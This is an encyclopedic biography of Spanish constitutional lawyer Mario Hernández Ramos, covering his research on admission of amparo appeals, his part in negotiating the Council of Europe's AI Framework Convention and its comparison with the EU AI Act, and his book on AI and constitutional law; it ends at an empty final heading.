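# Mario Hernández Ramos: constitutional lawyer and chair of the Council of Europe's AI committees

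## Education and academic career in constitutional law, from Salamanca to Madrid

Mario Hernández Ramos is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who teaches at the Complutense University of Madrid. Since April 2026 he has chaired the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which deals with AI for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states. From September 2024 he chaired its predecessor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI).

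He came to these posts through law. According to an official CV from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, he advised Spain's Ministry of Justice and led the Spanish delegation in the CAI, whose work produced the first legally binding international treaty on AI. In *The Difficult Road to the Framework Convention*, he explains that the treaty's main aim is to keep every activity in the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Constitutional lawyers deal with these subjects every day, but in his book *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el Derecho*, Hernández Ramos calls AI itself a discipline foreign to every jurist. He argues that constitutional lawyers must still take it up because it can give great power to whoever holds it.

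### The Council of Europe and its committees

The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is a separate organisation from the European Union. Its members include all 27 EU states and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. The EU can pass laws, such as the EU AI Act, that apply directly in its member states. The Council of Europe has no such power and works mainly through treaties, which governments negotiate and which bind only the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights. People who believe a member state has violated it can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, also in Strasbourg.

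Committees of experts do much of the Council of Europe's preparatory work. The Committee of Ministers, its decision-making body, creates them and sets their tasks and end dates, which the committees cannot extend themselves. On AI, the ministers first set up a temporary committee, CAHAI, to study whether a treaty was feasible. Its mandate ended in December 2021. Its successor, the CAI, negotiated the treaty and had a mandate until 31 December 2025. CDNET took over the next day. Committee members represent their governments and elect the chair, who leads the discussion within the mandate set by the ministers.

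### From Salamanca to the Complutense

Hernández Ramos earned his doctorate in constitutional law at the University of Salamanca. According to La Moncloa's CV, he received the extraordinary prize, an award for outstanding theses, and the mention "Doctor Europeus", which Spanish universities give only to doctorates with a research stay elsewhere in Europe and assessment by foreign academics.

In the acknowledgements of the AI book, Hernández Ramos calls Rafael Bustos Gisbert his *maestro* and, above all, his friend. In Spanish universities, a *maestro* is a senior scholar who guides a younger one's development, whether or not as thesis supervisor. Both men have written about the amparo appeal, a complaint to the Constitutional Court about a violation of fundamental rights. In 1999 Bustos Gisbert published an article asking whether the Spanish Constitution's model of the appeal had run its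 course. *El nuevo trámite de admisión del recurso de amparo constitucional* (Hernández Ramos, 2009) is a 423-page monograph on how the court decides which of these appeals to hear.

Hernández Ramos taught constitutional law at Salamanca. He collaborated with Gabriel Alejandro Martínez Hernández on a 2014 volume about the rule of law, democracy and global governance, according to the research portal of the Universidad Complutense de Madrid. He was still publishing as a Salamanca academic in the last 2016 issue of the *Revista Española de Derecho Constitucional*.

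In March 2021 the Complutense University of Madrid opened a competition for a post in its Department of Constitutional Law, and Hernández Ramos won it. The university appointed him *profesor titular* through the *Resolución de 22 de junio de 2021* (2021), which the official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, published on 30 June. A *profesor titular* has tenure and civil-servant status but ranks one step below a full professor, or *catedrático*.

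Hernández Ramos is a *profesor titular*, the rank below *catedrático*, according to the Universidad Complutense de Madrid's portal. *Encuesta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos fundamentales* (Aba, Balaguer and colleagues, 2025), a journal survey in which he took part, also lists him as *profesor titular*, beside four *catedráticos*. His rank is less clear on English pages. The Council of Europe, in *CDNET Chair participates in PACE Committee hearing on AI and human rights* (2026), calls him "Professor of Constitutional Law", which English speakers may take to mean the top rank.

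### Which complaints the Constitutional Court will hear

Before he worked on AI, Hernández Ramos mainly researched the admission of amparo appeals. In these appeals, people who say that a public authority has violated their fundamental rights turn to Spain's Constitutional Court, normally after going through the ordinary courts. Hernández Ramos (2015), in *El amparo constitucional. Doctrina y problemas actuales. La admisibilidad del recurso*, used the Court's own statistics to show that its twelve judges received 386 amparo appeals in 1981 and 11,471 in 2006. At the end of 2006, 13,883 appeals were still waiting for a decision on whether the Court would hear them. He wrote partly to warn the young Constitutional Court of the Dominican Republic, which he expected to face a similar load.

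Like other Spanish scholars, he partly blamed the Court. Its judges had read article 24 of the Constitution, the right to effective judicial protection, so broadly that many procedural mistakes could be grounds for a constitutional complaint. Around 85% of amparo appeals relied on that article.

Parliament responded with Organic Law 6/2007. Under the old rules, an applicant had to allege a violation of a fundamental right, and the Court could refuse the appeal for any defect on a statutory list, such as a plain lack of substance. The Court now admits an appeal only if it meets the formal requirements and also has "special constitutional significance", so an injury to the applicant is no longer enough. Under Article 50.1.b of the Court's governing law, that significance depends on the appeal's importance for interpreting the Constitution, for applying it or making it effective, and for determining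 the content and scope of fundamental rights.

The burden also shifted to applicants, who must explain why their case has this significance. In order 188/2008, the Court held that they must do so separately from their argument that their rights were violated. An application that omits this explanation fails, and the applicant cannot add it later.

The Court took two years to say much about what the phrase meant. In judgment 155/2009, of 25 June 2009, it set out seven situations in which an appeal could qualify, adding that the list was open:

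- (a) the appeal raises an aspect of a fundamental right on which the Court has no case law;
- (b) it gives the Court occasion to clarify or change its case law, whether after internal reflection or because society, legislation or the case law of international human rights bodies has changed;
- (c) the violation stems from a statute or another general rule;
- (d) it stems from a repeated reading of a statute by the ordinary courts that the Constitutional Court considers harmful to the right;
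- (e) the ordinary courts generally and repeatedly disregard the Court's case law on the right, or contradict one another about it;
- (f) a court manifestly refuses to follow the Constitutional Court's case law;
- (g) the case matters beyond its own facts, because of its general social, economic or political consequences.

In an invented case, a city fines a woman for an offence she denies. She asks the judge to hear the only witness, the judge refuses without giving a reason, and she loses. In this example, the Constitutional Court has held many times that such a refusal violates the right to present relevant evidence. The judge has therefore violated her right, but the law on the point is settled, which rules out (a) and (b). One judge is at fault, not a statute or a line of decisions, so (c) and (d) do not help her. Other courts follow the case law, and this judge overlooked it without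 defying it, which rules out (e) and (f). Nobody else has much at stake in the fine. The Court can refuse to hear her case, and it need only cite the provision that allows it to do so.

Hernández Ramos does not object to that result. In *Incumplimiento de la buena administración de justicia del Tribunal Constitucional* (2016), he takes the view that an isolated breach of the Court's case law should not count as specially significant. He is troubled that applicants could not tell in advance which cases would count.

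### The argument about legal certainty

In a seminar paper from about 2013, *La especial trascendencia constitucional como criterio de admisión del recurso de amparo*, Hernández Ramos asked whether special constitutional significance was an indeterminate legal concept, of the kind that courts routinely define over time, or plain legal uncertainty. He found that applicants by then knew how to argue significance, because the Court had explained the procedure and collected its requirements in a single judgment. But more than six years after the reform, they still did not know what significance meant and could not predict which appeals the Court would accept, an uncertainty he called unacceptable.

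The cause was that the Court rarely said what made an accepted case significant. It did not publish its refusals, so applicants could learn only from the appeals it accepted. Hernández Ramos counted the amparo judgments and found that the Court had stated its reason for admission in 4 of 102 in 2011, 6 of 124 in 2012, 23 of 87 in 2013 and 15 of 109 in 2014, or 11.37% over the four years. The figures are not entirely certain. For 2013, his earlier count was 25 of 76, and the later article mentions four more judgments from that year in which the Court gave a reason outside the seven situations. On any of these counts, most judgments did not state the reason for admission.

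Of the grounds for admission, the Court most often named situation (a), new questions of law, which were easy to recognise. Situation (e), widespread disregard of the Court's case law, seemed to Hernández Ramos to be among the most common real grounds, but the Court hardly ever mentioned it. People complaining that the courts kept ignoring established rights therefore had the least guidance on how to get their cases admitted.

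The European Court of Human Rights considered the reform in *Arribas Antón v. Spain*, decided on 20 January 2015. Agustín Arribas Antón worked at a psychiatric centre whose director had disciplined him. He lost in the ordinary courts, and the Constitutional Court refused his amparo appeal because he had not shown its special significance. In Strasbourg he argued that proof of a violation should be enough. The Spanish government replied that the ordinary courts were the main guardians of rights and that two of them had already given him a reasoned answer.

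The Strasbourg court found no violation. It accepted the purpose of the reform and agreed that a constitutional court may set stricter conditions than an ordinary one and may refuse appeals by simply citing the statute. But it also held that legal certainty required the Spanish court to define special significance and to explain how it applied the test in the appeals it admitted. Hernández Ramos read the second requirement as a veiled warning. That is a strong reading, since Spain won the case, but the Constitutional Court seems to have read the ruling in much the same way. In its first judgment afterwards, 9/2015, it accepted that legal certainty obliged it to state how an appeal met the test. Hernández Ramos checked the judgments published up to October 2016 and found that it had failed to do so in only 14.7% of the admitted cases.

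Because the reasons were on record, he could also see which kinds of cases the filter admitted. Situations (a) and (b), which serve the development of the law, accounted for 57.84% of admissions, while situations (c) to (f), which serve the enforcement of existing rights, accounted for 11.76%.

### Disagreement over the filter

The legal scholar Joaquín Urías Martínez had argued in 2014 that a case had special significance if the Court wished to rule on it, and that the Court perhaps did not need to explain why it admitted a case. This argument has some merit. If the filter is meant to let twelve judges choose the cases that develop the law, requiring them to fit each choice into a category works against that purpose, and some of the judges had themselves said that they did not want to be bound by a fixed list. Hernández Ramos rejected the argument because the Constitutional Court is a court.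 When it gives reasons, future applicants know what to expect and others can check what the judges are doing. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, whose admission rules Spain had largely copied, generally gives reasons.

Other critics went further than he did and attacked the filter itself. Ruiz Tarrías (2010), in *Recensión de la obra*, a review of the 2009 monograph, argued that the new requirement substantially changed the legal nature of the amparo appeal. Valdés Dal-Ré, then a judge of the Constitutional Court, and Santiago Redondo (2016) also considered the changes far more than formal. Villacorta Mancebo, in *La poco feliz idea (y realidad) de objetivar nuestro Recurso de amparo*, called it an unfortunate idea to make the amparo "objective", so that it served the legal order more than the injured person.

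Hernández Ramos gave the reform more credit. In 2015 he pointed out that the number of cases awaiting an admission decision had fallen from 12,225 in 2007 to 3,165 in 2010, as Parliament had wanted. His narrower reservation concerned people who suffer grave harm in cases of no wider legal interest. German law lets its constitutional court hear a complaint when refusal would do the applicant especially serious harm. Spain did not copy that clause, and he cited order 28/2013 as an example of Spain's Constitutional Court firmly rejecting appeals on this basis. Valdés Dal-Ré dissented from that order. Yet in the seminar paper Hernández Ramos had noted that the Court did admit complaints about suspected torture that were of little doctrinal interest but mattered greatly to the person involved, without ever openly acknowledging it. He thought the Court should reconsider the question.

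The wider dispute continues. Rodríguez Ramos (2025), in *¿Crisis del amparo constitucional?*, describes the amparo as a dying institution that needs palliative care before it can be reborn.

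## Spain's delegate in the negotiation of the AI treaty, to 2024

Hernández Ramos came to AI policy through the Ministry of Justice. According to La Moncloa's CV, which gives no dates, he worked as an adviser in the minister's office, in the State Secretariat and in the directorate-general for international legal cooperation and human rights. The Council of Europe's *Members of the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2021), dated 29 November, describes him as a law professor and adviser in the minister's office, so he was an adviser there five months after the Complutense made him *profesor titular*.

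He is the first of five Spanish names on that list, but he was a latecomer. By then CAHAI had been at work for two years and had about a month left. When one of its working groups met in September 2020 to plan the feasibility study, Spain's member was Alberto Gago Fernández, an adviser to the state secretary for digital affairs and AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020). Hernández Ramos was not in the group.

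The successor committee, the CAI, first met in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2022) names Hernández Ramos as head of the Spanish delegation and a member of the Bureau, the small group of delegates that helps the chair direct the committee's work. His two Spanish colleagues came from the interior and economy ministries, but he is listed only as a law professor. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2024) for the last negotiating session describes him the same way and places him first of six Spaniards. He may still have advised the Justice Ministry in those years, since such lists do not always give every post. La Moncloa's CV adds that he coordinated several CAI working groups on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not name them.

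### From a feasibility study to a treaty

The Committee of Ministers adopted CAHAI's terms of reference on 11 September 2019. According to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes Ad Hoc Committee on AI*, the ministers asked CAHAI to carry out the feasibility study, consult widely and develop possible elements of a legal framework.

Much of the later treaty was already under discussion in 2020. At a plenary held by video in July, Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino recommended a binding instrument of common principles, with detailed non-binding rules for particular sectors, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020). Most delegations in the September working group liked the idea. A few thought existing human rights treaties might be enough, and wanted the study to identify the gaps before anyone proposed a new treaty.

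The group also disagreed about whether to define AI. One delegation pointed to the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on biomedicine, which sets principles and prohibitions without defining biomedicine. Others feared that any definition would soon be out of date. The group eventually preferred a technologically neutral definition based on the effects of AI. It did not decide whether the treaty should ban some uses outright.

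CAHAI approved the feasibility study on 17 December 2020. Hernández Ramos (2024) describes it in *El marco jurídico regulatorio europeo de la inteligencia artificial* as the basis for the CAI's work. The CAI's mandate was to draw up a legal framework that could include a binding treaty of general principles and other instruments for particular sectors. The committee had a first draft, the "zero draft", by August 2022, and the Council of Europe (2022) scheduled a first reading for September.

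On 21 November 2022 the EU's member governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the treaty for the Union, which was then writing its own AI law and did not want the two texts to conflict. National delegations, including Spain's, kept their seats and coordinated with the Commission in Brussels and Strasbourg. As head of the Spanish delegation, Hernández Ramos probably had much of his influence through helping to shape the EU's common position.

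The hardest question was how to regulate private companies. Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada, all with strong AI industries, said they could not accept rules as thorough for companies as for public bodies. The EU and most of its members refused to accept less. According to Hernández Ramos, the negotiation made no progress on this point for months.

The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on in December 2023, broke the deadlock. Because the Act binds both companies and public bodies, most EU states, among which Hernández Ramos singles out Spain, saw little sense in repeating its standards in the treaty if that meant losing the countries with big AI industries. The CAI still settled the matter only in the last minutes of its last negotiating plenary, in March 2024.

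This account comes from the leader of one of the delegations and flatters his own government, but it is plausible. Spain held the rotating presidency of the EU Council in the second half of 2023 and led the talks on the AI Act for the member governments, so its officials knew what the Act would cover.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page lists the first signatories: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Montenegro signed soon after. The EU signed on behalf of its 27 members, so Spain is not listed by name. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three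 Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

### What the Framework Convention requires

The treaty has 36 articles and places obligations on governments, not directly on hospitals or software companies. Each party must adopt or keep laws and other measures that produce the required result, and Article 1 lets it adjust those measures to how severe and how likely the harm is.

After long argument, the negotiators agreed on a definition of AI close to the one that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had revised in November 2023. Under this definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Hernández Ramos ranks three of these outputs by autonomy, from predictions through recommendations to decisions. A car's software makes a prediction when it identifies a group of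 pixels as a pedestrian, and a decision when it stops the car. A music service makes a recommendation when it suggests a song.

Articles 7 to 13 contain the principles:

- respect for human dignity and individual autonomy;
- transparency and oversight;
- accountability and responsibility;
- equality and non-discrimination;
- privacy and the protection of personal data;
- reliability;
- safe innovation, which includes controlled settings for testing new systems.

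Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that there are records of how it works and how it is used. Those affected must be able to get enough information to contest a decision, and be able to complain to a competent authority. States must also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, as the context requires.

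Under Article 16, each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also consider a moratorium or ban on uses it finds incompatible with these principles. The treaty does not ban any specific use. HUDERIA, a non-binding method the CAI developed later, is meant to help with the risk assessments.

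Article 3 sets the treaty's scope. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a state must "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it ratifies the treaty, the state declares whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change that declaration at any time. It must report within two years, and periodically after that, on what it has done.

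The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it. States may choose whether to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### The criticism

Hernández Ramos reports that civil society representatives in the CAI strongly criticised the bargain over companies. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, had already asked CAHAI in July 2020 not to confine its work to the public sector. Hernández Ramos accepts much of the criticism, writing that the bargain lowered the treaty's general standards and left each state to regulate companies as it chose, by means that need not be legally binding.

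He gives a fuller answer on national security. In an October 2022 opinion for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which Hernández Ramos cites, Douwe Korff had argued that the treaty should cover it. Hernández Ramos replies that a state does not escape its human rights obligations by using AI. The European Court of Human Rights has growing case law on terrorism and mass surveillance, and parties must read the new treaty together with their existing commitments.

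That is true, but the Strasbourg court has no jurisdiction over the United States or Israel, which both signed the treaty in Vilnius. Even in Europe, a court usually acts after someone complains of harm, often years later, whereas Article 16 is supposed to catch harm before it happens. The case law therefore does little to constrain a security service that does not have to make the assessment.

Enforcement was also a concern from the beginning. Access Now told the July 2020 plenary that self-assessment could not guarantee fundamental rights, and it called for clear oversight bodies. The treaty requires each party to have effective oversight mechanisms but gives it wide discretion over their form and number. The only body above them is a Conference of the Parties, in which governments follow one another's progress, and it cannot impose fines. Hernández Ramos acknowledges that the EU's system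 is much more thorough.

Non-governmental organisations also complained that governments had kept them out of the group that drafted the treaty. They had had a more direct role in 2020, when Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, helped draft three chapters of the feasibility study. Observers could still attend plenaries during the treaty talks. The International Chamber of Commerce attended the January 2023 plenary and planned to share the developing draft with its members (ICC, 2023). The complaint still seems fair, because attending plenaries is a poor substitute for joining the group where delegates settle the wording. Hernández Ramos does not discuss the complaint in his article. In his later message as CAI chair, he praised the civil society representatives for their part in preparing the treaty.

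### The treaty beside the EU AI Act

His main defence of the treaty is that nobody should read it alone. The article, which the *Revista Española de Derecho Europeo* published in late 2024, compares it with the EU AI Act and concludes that the two complement each other. These are the main points of the comparison:

| | EU AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EU powers over the internal market and personal data | States' general power to conclude treaties |
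| Aim | A better internal market and human-centred AI, with protection for health, safety and rights | AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Dignity and autonomy | Only in the introductory recitals, which do not bind | A binding duty in Article 7 |
| Definition of AI | Close to the OECD's | Close to the OECD's |
| Who has duties | Providers, importers, distributors and professional users | The states that ratify, and the EU |
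| Private companies | The Act does not distinguish them from public bodies | Each state chooses its means |
| Private individuals | Exempt for personal, non-professional use | No such exemption; states must protect people from one another |
| Risk | Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | States grade their measures by severity and likelihood |
| Security and defence | Outside the Act | Defence outside; states may leave out national security |
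| Research | Mostly exempt before release, except tests in real conditions | Exempt before release, unless tests could interfere with rights |
| Supervision | A European board, national authorities and penalties | A Conference of the Parties and national oversight |
| Start | Fixed dates, with most rules from August 2026 on the 2024 timetable | After five ratifications |

Hernández Ramos prefers the treaty's drafting to that of the EU's AI Act, which he finds hard to get through. The Act has 180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes, and mixes the protection of rights with product certification.

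One of his two arguments for complementarity concerns what each organisation has the power to regulate. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and it wrote the AI Act mainly as a law for the single market. The Act protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but these are not the same as those in Spain's Constitution or in all the treaties Spain has ratified. The EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

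The EU has to address democracy and the rule of law indirectly. When its Court of Justice ruled against changes to the judiciary in Poland and Hungary, it relied on narrower provisions that Hernández Ramos calls "proxy" rights, such as the right to an effective remedy. The Council of Europe can address democracy and the rule of law directly, so in his view the treaty covers constitutional matters that a market law cannot fully cover.

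The treaty also differs from the AI Act in geographic reach. The AI Act governs the EU market, including foreign companies that sell there or whose systems produce results used there. The treaty is open to countries on other continents, several of which helped write it. Its wording is general because countries with very different legal systems had to agree on it.

On national security the argument gives no help, since both texts leave it out. Elsewhere its strength depends on the case.

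### One benefits office under both texts

Suppose a Spanish regional government uses a program to score housing benefit claims for the likelihood of fraud, and officials stop payment when the score is high. A woman with two part-time jobs loses her benefit because the program counted one salary twice.

The AI Act treats systems that control access to essential public benefits as high-risk. The provider must manage the program's risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical documentation and logs, make the results understandable to the officials and allow human supervision. Someone following these rules might well have found the double counting before the woman lost her money. Article 86, which his comparison does not mention, also gives her a right to an explanation of the program's role in the decision.

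The treaty covers the office too, even if a private contractor runs the program for it. Once the treaty binds Spain, the state must have measures to assess how the program affects the woman's rights and must give her a way to contest the decision. Much of this repeats the AI Act. The treaty adds most when a program is not on the EU's high-risk list, because most of the Act's duties would then not apply, but the treaty's principles would still cover any AI system the office used. Those principles are general, however, and Hernández Ramos says most of them need national legislation to make them concrete. Until Spain passes that legislation, her lawyer would probably start with the AI Act.

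His argument looks much stronger if the office is in Moldova, which signed the treaty in Vilnius but is not in the EU. The AI Act would not normally apply there. After ratification, the treaty would give the woman protection that EU law does not, and Moldova could not opt out of it for a public office.

If a Moldovan bank used a similar program to refuse her a loan, Moldova would have to address the risk, but it could choose measures weaker than the treaty's own principles and later change its declaration. A Spanish bank that scored her creditworthiness this way would have to comply with the AI Act. Inside the EU, the Act therefore makes up for the treaty's concession on companies, and Hernández Ramos and his fellow negotiators could rely on it there, but the Moldovan borrower has no second law to protect her.

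## His book on AI and constitutional law, 2024 to 2025

Alongside the treaty work, Hernández Ramos wrote a long essay on how AI affects constitutional law. It won the 2024 Francisco Tomás y Valiente prize, which Spain's Constitutional Court awards with the Centre for Political and Constitutional Studies, a state research and publishing body. The two institutions created the prize in 1996 in memory of Tomás y Valiente, a legal historian and former president of the Court whom the terrorist group ETA had murdered. The prize is worth 12,000 euros and goes to an unpublished work on the Constitution or constitutional justice.

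The Tribunal Constitucional (2025) announced the unanimous decision in a press note on 4 February 2025. The jury, headed by the Court's president, Cándido Conde-Pumpido, praised the topical subject and the variety of perspectives. Hernández Ramos had argued for years that the Court should give fuller reasons for its decisions.

The Court and the Centre agreed on 11 June 2025 to publish the essay together. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 12 de junio de 2025* (2025) sets its length at 352 pages and the print run at 600 copies. Some footnotes give 18 July 2025 as the date Hernández Ramos last checked a web page, so he was still revising the essay that summer.

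The book came out of "Strengthening democracy and the rule of law through artificial intelligence", a research project funded by Spain's Ministry of Science and Innovation. Constitutional lawyers and technical experts on the project also wrote a glossary of AI terms together so that the two professions could understand each other. Hernández Ramos accepts that AI can strengthen institutions and rights, but he thinks constitutional lawyers should start with the dangers.

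### From political technology to a new social pact

Hernández Ramos begins *El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en el Derecho Constitucional* with the claim that technology is not politically neutral. He follows the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who holds that a technology shapes the ends for which people use it. People with particular interests design AI systems for particular goals. Hernández Ramos therefore rejects the idea that an AI would govern well because it wants nothing for itself. He also rejects the idea that an AI's results must be objective because they rest on mathematics.

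A few pages later he writes that technology is not usually good or bad in itself and that everything depends on how it is used. This fits poorly with the opening, because if a tool shapes its users' aims, good intentions alone cannot control all its effects.

He then turns to decisions and, citing the organisation AlgorithmWatch, lists programs already in use in Europe. One profiled job applicants in Finland from their personal emails. Others allocated treatment in Italy's public health system, sorted unemployed people in Poland and looked for welfare fraud in the Netherlands. He borrows the philosopher John Danaher's word "algocracy" for the power that automated systems exercise.

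His main worry here is legitimacy. An official who ranks unemployed people uses powers granted by a parliament and can be held accountable for how they use them. When a program does the ranking, the person affected may not learn how it reached the result, why a program was used at all, or how much its output counted in the decision. Making the program more accurate would not explain the last two.

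Constitutions developed mainly to restrain the state, but Hernández Ramos argues that public power is no longer the main threat to fundamental rights or democracy. His example from the private sector is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. He describes it as a private body that Meta tries to pass off as a kind of court protecting users' rights. He wants a constitutional framework that subjects both public and private power to safeguards and procedures, without the state running the market.

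The shift is real, but he overstates it. Three of the four programs above served public tasks in health care, employment and welfare. A company can influence what people read or buy, but usually only a public authority can stop someone's benefits or imprison them. His examples support treating companies as an additional threat more than they support treating the state as a lesser one.

This leads him to human dignity and individual autonomy, which he wants to make much more central to the legal order. AI systems work with a digital representation of a person, built from data, which he argues does not reflect the real person. Someone may therefore be harmed by a decision based on a profile that fits them badly. He believes constitutional law must prevent this growing use of AI from devaluing human beings.

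The social pact, which comes last, is the idea that citizens hand power to representatives who decide in their name under agreed limits. If companies and automated systems now hold much of that power, the old agreement no longer covers everyone who exercises it. In the introduction, Hernández Ramos says only that this "perhaps" demands a new pact. The title of his fourth chapter presents the idea as a question, and in the chapter he asks who exercises power in an algorithmic society, over whom and how. He ends by calling for AI to be bound by basic constitutional principles and for a new contract based on trust.

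He deliberately leaves much else open, saying that he does not mean to cover any of his topics exhaustively and that some are too complex for more than a first orientation. He also writes of a founding moment for a "global society", but sets China's AI rules aside "for obvious reasons" that he does not state, although a worldwide pact would have to deal with those rules.

### Democracy

A 2025 survey by Aba and colleagues in the journal *Teoría y Realidad Constitucional* includes a short version of his views on democracy. He divides the democratic process into the free formation of public opinion, the work of representative bodies, and elections. AI can help or harm each. A politician can use AI targeting to find out what voters need or to manipulate them.

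He notes that false content is not new, but that AI produces and spreads it on a scale that people cannot check. He therefore thinks societies will need AI to detect deepfakes and networks of chatbots, along with certification and trusted organisations that flag false material. He expects people will soon be unable to tell AI-generated content online from real content.

He also warned that coordinated use of existing systems could make an election collapse, although nobody had yet seen this happen. Answering the same question, Miguel Presno Linera of the University of Oviedo pointed to Romania as a case that came close. Its Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after reports of thousands of fake TikTok accounts and unlabelled political advertising. The case shows that a court may cancel a vote over online interference, but it does not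 show how much AI contributed or whether AI changed the result. Lorenzo Cotino Hueso of the University of Valencia cautioned that nobody had reliably proved that a disinformation campaign had decided any election.

The book's chapter on democracy also discusses a more basic objection to government by algorithm. Hernández Ramos contrasts the knowledge AI offers with democracy as a way of deciding. For example, a program might predict which budget would produce the most growth, but citizens would still have to decide whether growth mattered more than shorter hospital queues.

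### The rule of law and fundamental rights

On the rule of law, Hernández Ramos returns to the subject of his work on the amparo appeal, that people must be able to know the rules in advance and learn the reasons for decisions. In *Council of Europe*, a 2025 article for the website Innovation News Network, he applies this to the dispute over whether to regulate AI at all. Someone harmed by an AI system can already sue, and a judge cannot refuse to decide just because no AI law exists. Without specific rules, however, the judge has to improvise, and neither the victim nor the company can predict the outcome. He concludes that the useful questions are what to regulate, how, by whom and on which principles.

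This is a good answer to people who think that no AI law means no legal risk. It is a weaker one to those who fear badly written rules, and he himself finds the EU AI Act hard to get through.

Two classic principles need a new reading, in his view. The principle of legality should require designers to build constitutional values into a system from its first conception. Legal certainty should come to include several more technical demands:

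- transparency about the system;
- explainability, so that the people who use or face a decision can understand it;
- interpretability, so that developers can follow how the system reached its output;
- traceability of the steps behind a result;
- auditability, so that outsiders can check and certify the system.

The book describes the life cycle of an AI system to help lawyers find where a violation is likely to begin. Designers choose the problem and collect data, developers train and test the model, and users put it into use.

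Hernández Ramos finds it hard to name a fundamental right that AI cannot affect, but singles out three. The first is data protection. AI developers reuse so much personal data that individual consent loses much of its importance, and the rules that limit data to a stated purpose and the minimum necessary become harder to apply.

The second is equality, where he warns about "proxy" data, harmless details that stand in for protected ones. He gives the example of shoe size. If an employer deletes every applicant's sex but keeps their work boot size, a program trained on past hiring can still learn to prefer large sizes, and therefore men. Postcodes can have a similar effect in predictive policing, where data from districts with more recorded crime may count against their residents.

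The third is effective judicial protection, the right behind most of the amparo appeals he had studied. Courts must be able to review any public or private decision involving AI that affects someone's rights. For that, the person has to know that an AI system was involved and how much weight it had in the decision.

### New rights or better guarantees

Seven Spanish constitutional lawyers were asked the same six questions in the survey. Two of the questions were whether the Constitution needs new fundamental rights because of AI, and whether existing rights need new guarantees, meaning the procedures and institutions that make rights effective.

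| | New rights in the Constitution | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Aba Catoira | Not needed; interpret existing rights | Transparency and independent supervisors |
| Balaguer Callejón | Rethink the system of rights; adapt it through the courts if reform fails | Change how platforms design their algorithms |
| Cotino Hueso | Possible, but laws and case law come first | Collective protection, prevention and strong supervisors |
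| Hernández Ramos | No new substantive rights, but more weight for dignity and autonomy | Procedural rights and a new reading of old principles |
| Presno Linera | Not for now | Specialised bodies and prior impact assessments |
| Rebollo Delgado | No; adapt existing rights | AI systems that detect and reverse violations |
| Tudela Aranda | General principles first, with a right to transparency | Stronger courts and preventive bodies |

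Hernández Ramos argues that most of the proposed new rights are existing rights in a new setting. The right to an explanation of an automated decision, for instance, follows from legal certainty. He also thinks people demand new rights mainly where regulation is missing, which is why he finds the demand mostly in American writing. In Europe, he would add rights that help people use the ones they already have, such as a right to enough information to challenge a system. He is open to a right to "algorithmic due process" that would also apply against companies, but does not define its content.

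He does, however, want the Constitution to give dignity and autonomy more importance, and he suggests letting people go to court when an AI system undermines either. Article 10 already names dignity, but nobody can bring an amparo appeal on that article alone. A claim that a person can take to court is a right in the ordinary sense, so on this point he is closer to the reformers than he seemed in his first answer.

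Presno Linera defends the existing catalogue of rights using the example of "neurorights", which are meant to protect the mind from technology. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity, but he argues that Spain's Constitution already covers mental privacy through the rights to privacy and data protection, and personal identity through moral integrity and freedom of thought. He wants legislation instead, including rules on AI in election campaigns.

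Cotino Hueso (2025), in *Encuesta*, reaches a similar position and warns against empty declarations. Spain's Parliament included "digital rights" in a 2018 law, but they had neither constitutional rank nor enough detailed rules to make a practical difference. He asks for budgets, deterrent penalties and independent authorities, and doubts that Spain's AI supervision agency is independent enough.

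His account of collective harm shows a weakness in the plan to let individuals sue. Cotino Hueso compares some of AI's effects to environmental damage, which can be serious for a society even if no single person can show much loss. A voter who sees manipulated posts for a month will struggle to prove that they changed her vote. Yet Hernández Ramos calls protecting individual autonomy perhaps the main legal answer to the threat to democracy. That protection would help this voter much less than it would help someone denied a benefit by a program.

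Francisco Balaguer Callejón of the University of Granada traces the problem to the platforms' business model. He argues that platforms fragment public debate because algorithms that provoke more interaction bring in more advertising money. He would require different designs, so that the law addresses the causes and not only the effects. Hernández Ramos agrees that fundamental rights must bind the large technology companies, but leaves open how legal doctrine can achieve this when most of them operate across borders.

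He thinks only large organisations such as the EU and the Council of Europe are powerful enough to confront these companies. But he also accuses the EU of trying to monopolise digital law, and asks how far it may use its powers over the market to regulate rights that national constitutions protect. Balaguer Callejón is less worried about this, since many conflicts over rights now arise when people act as consumers, and market law can apply to those.

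### General AI and human control

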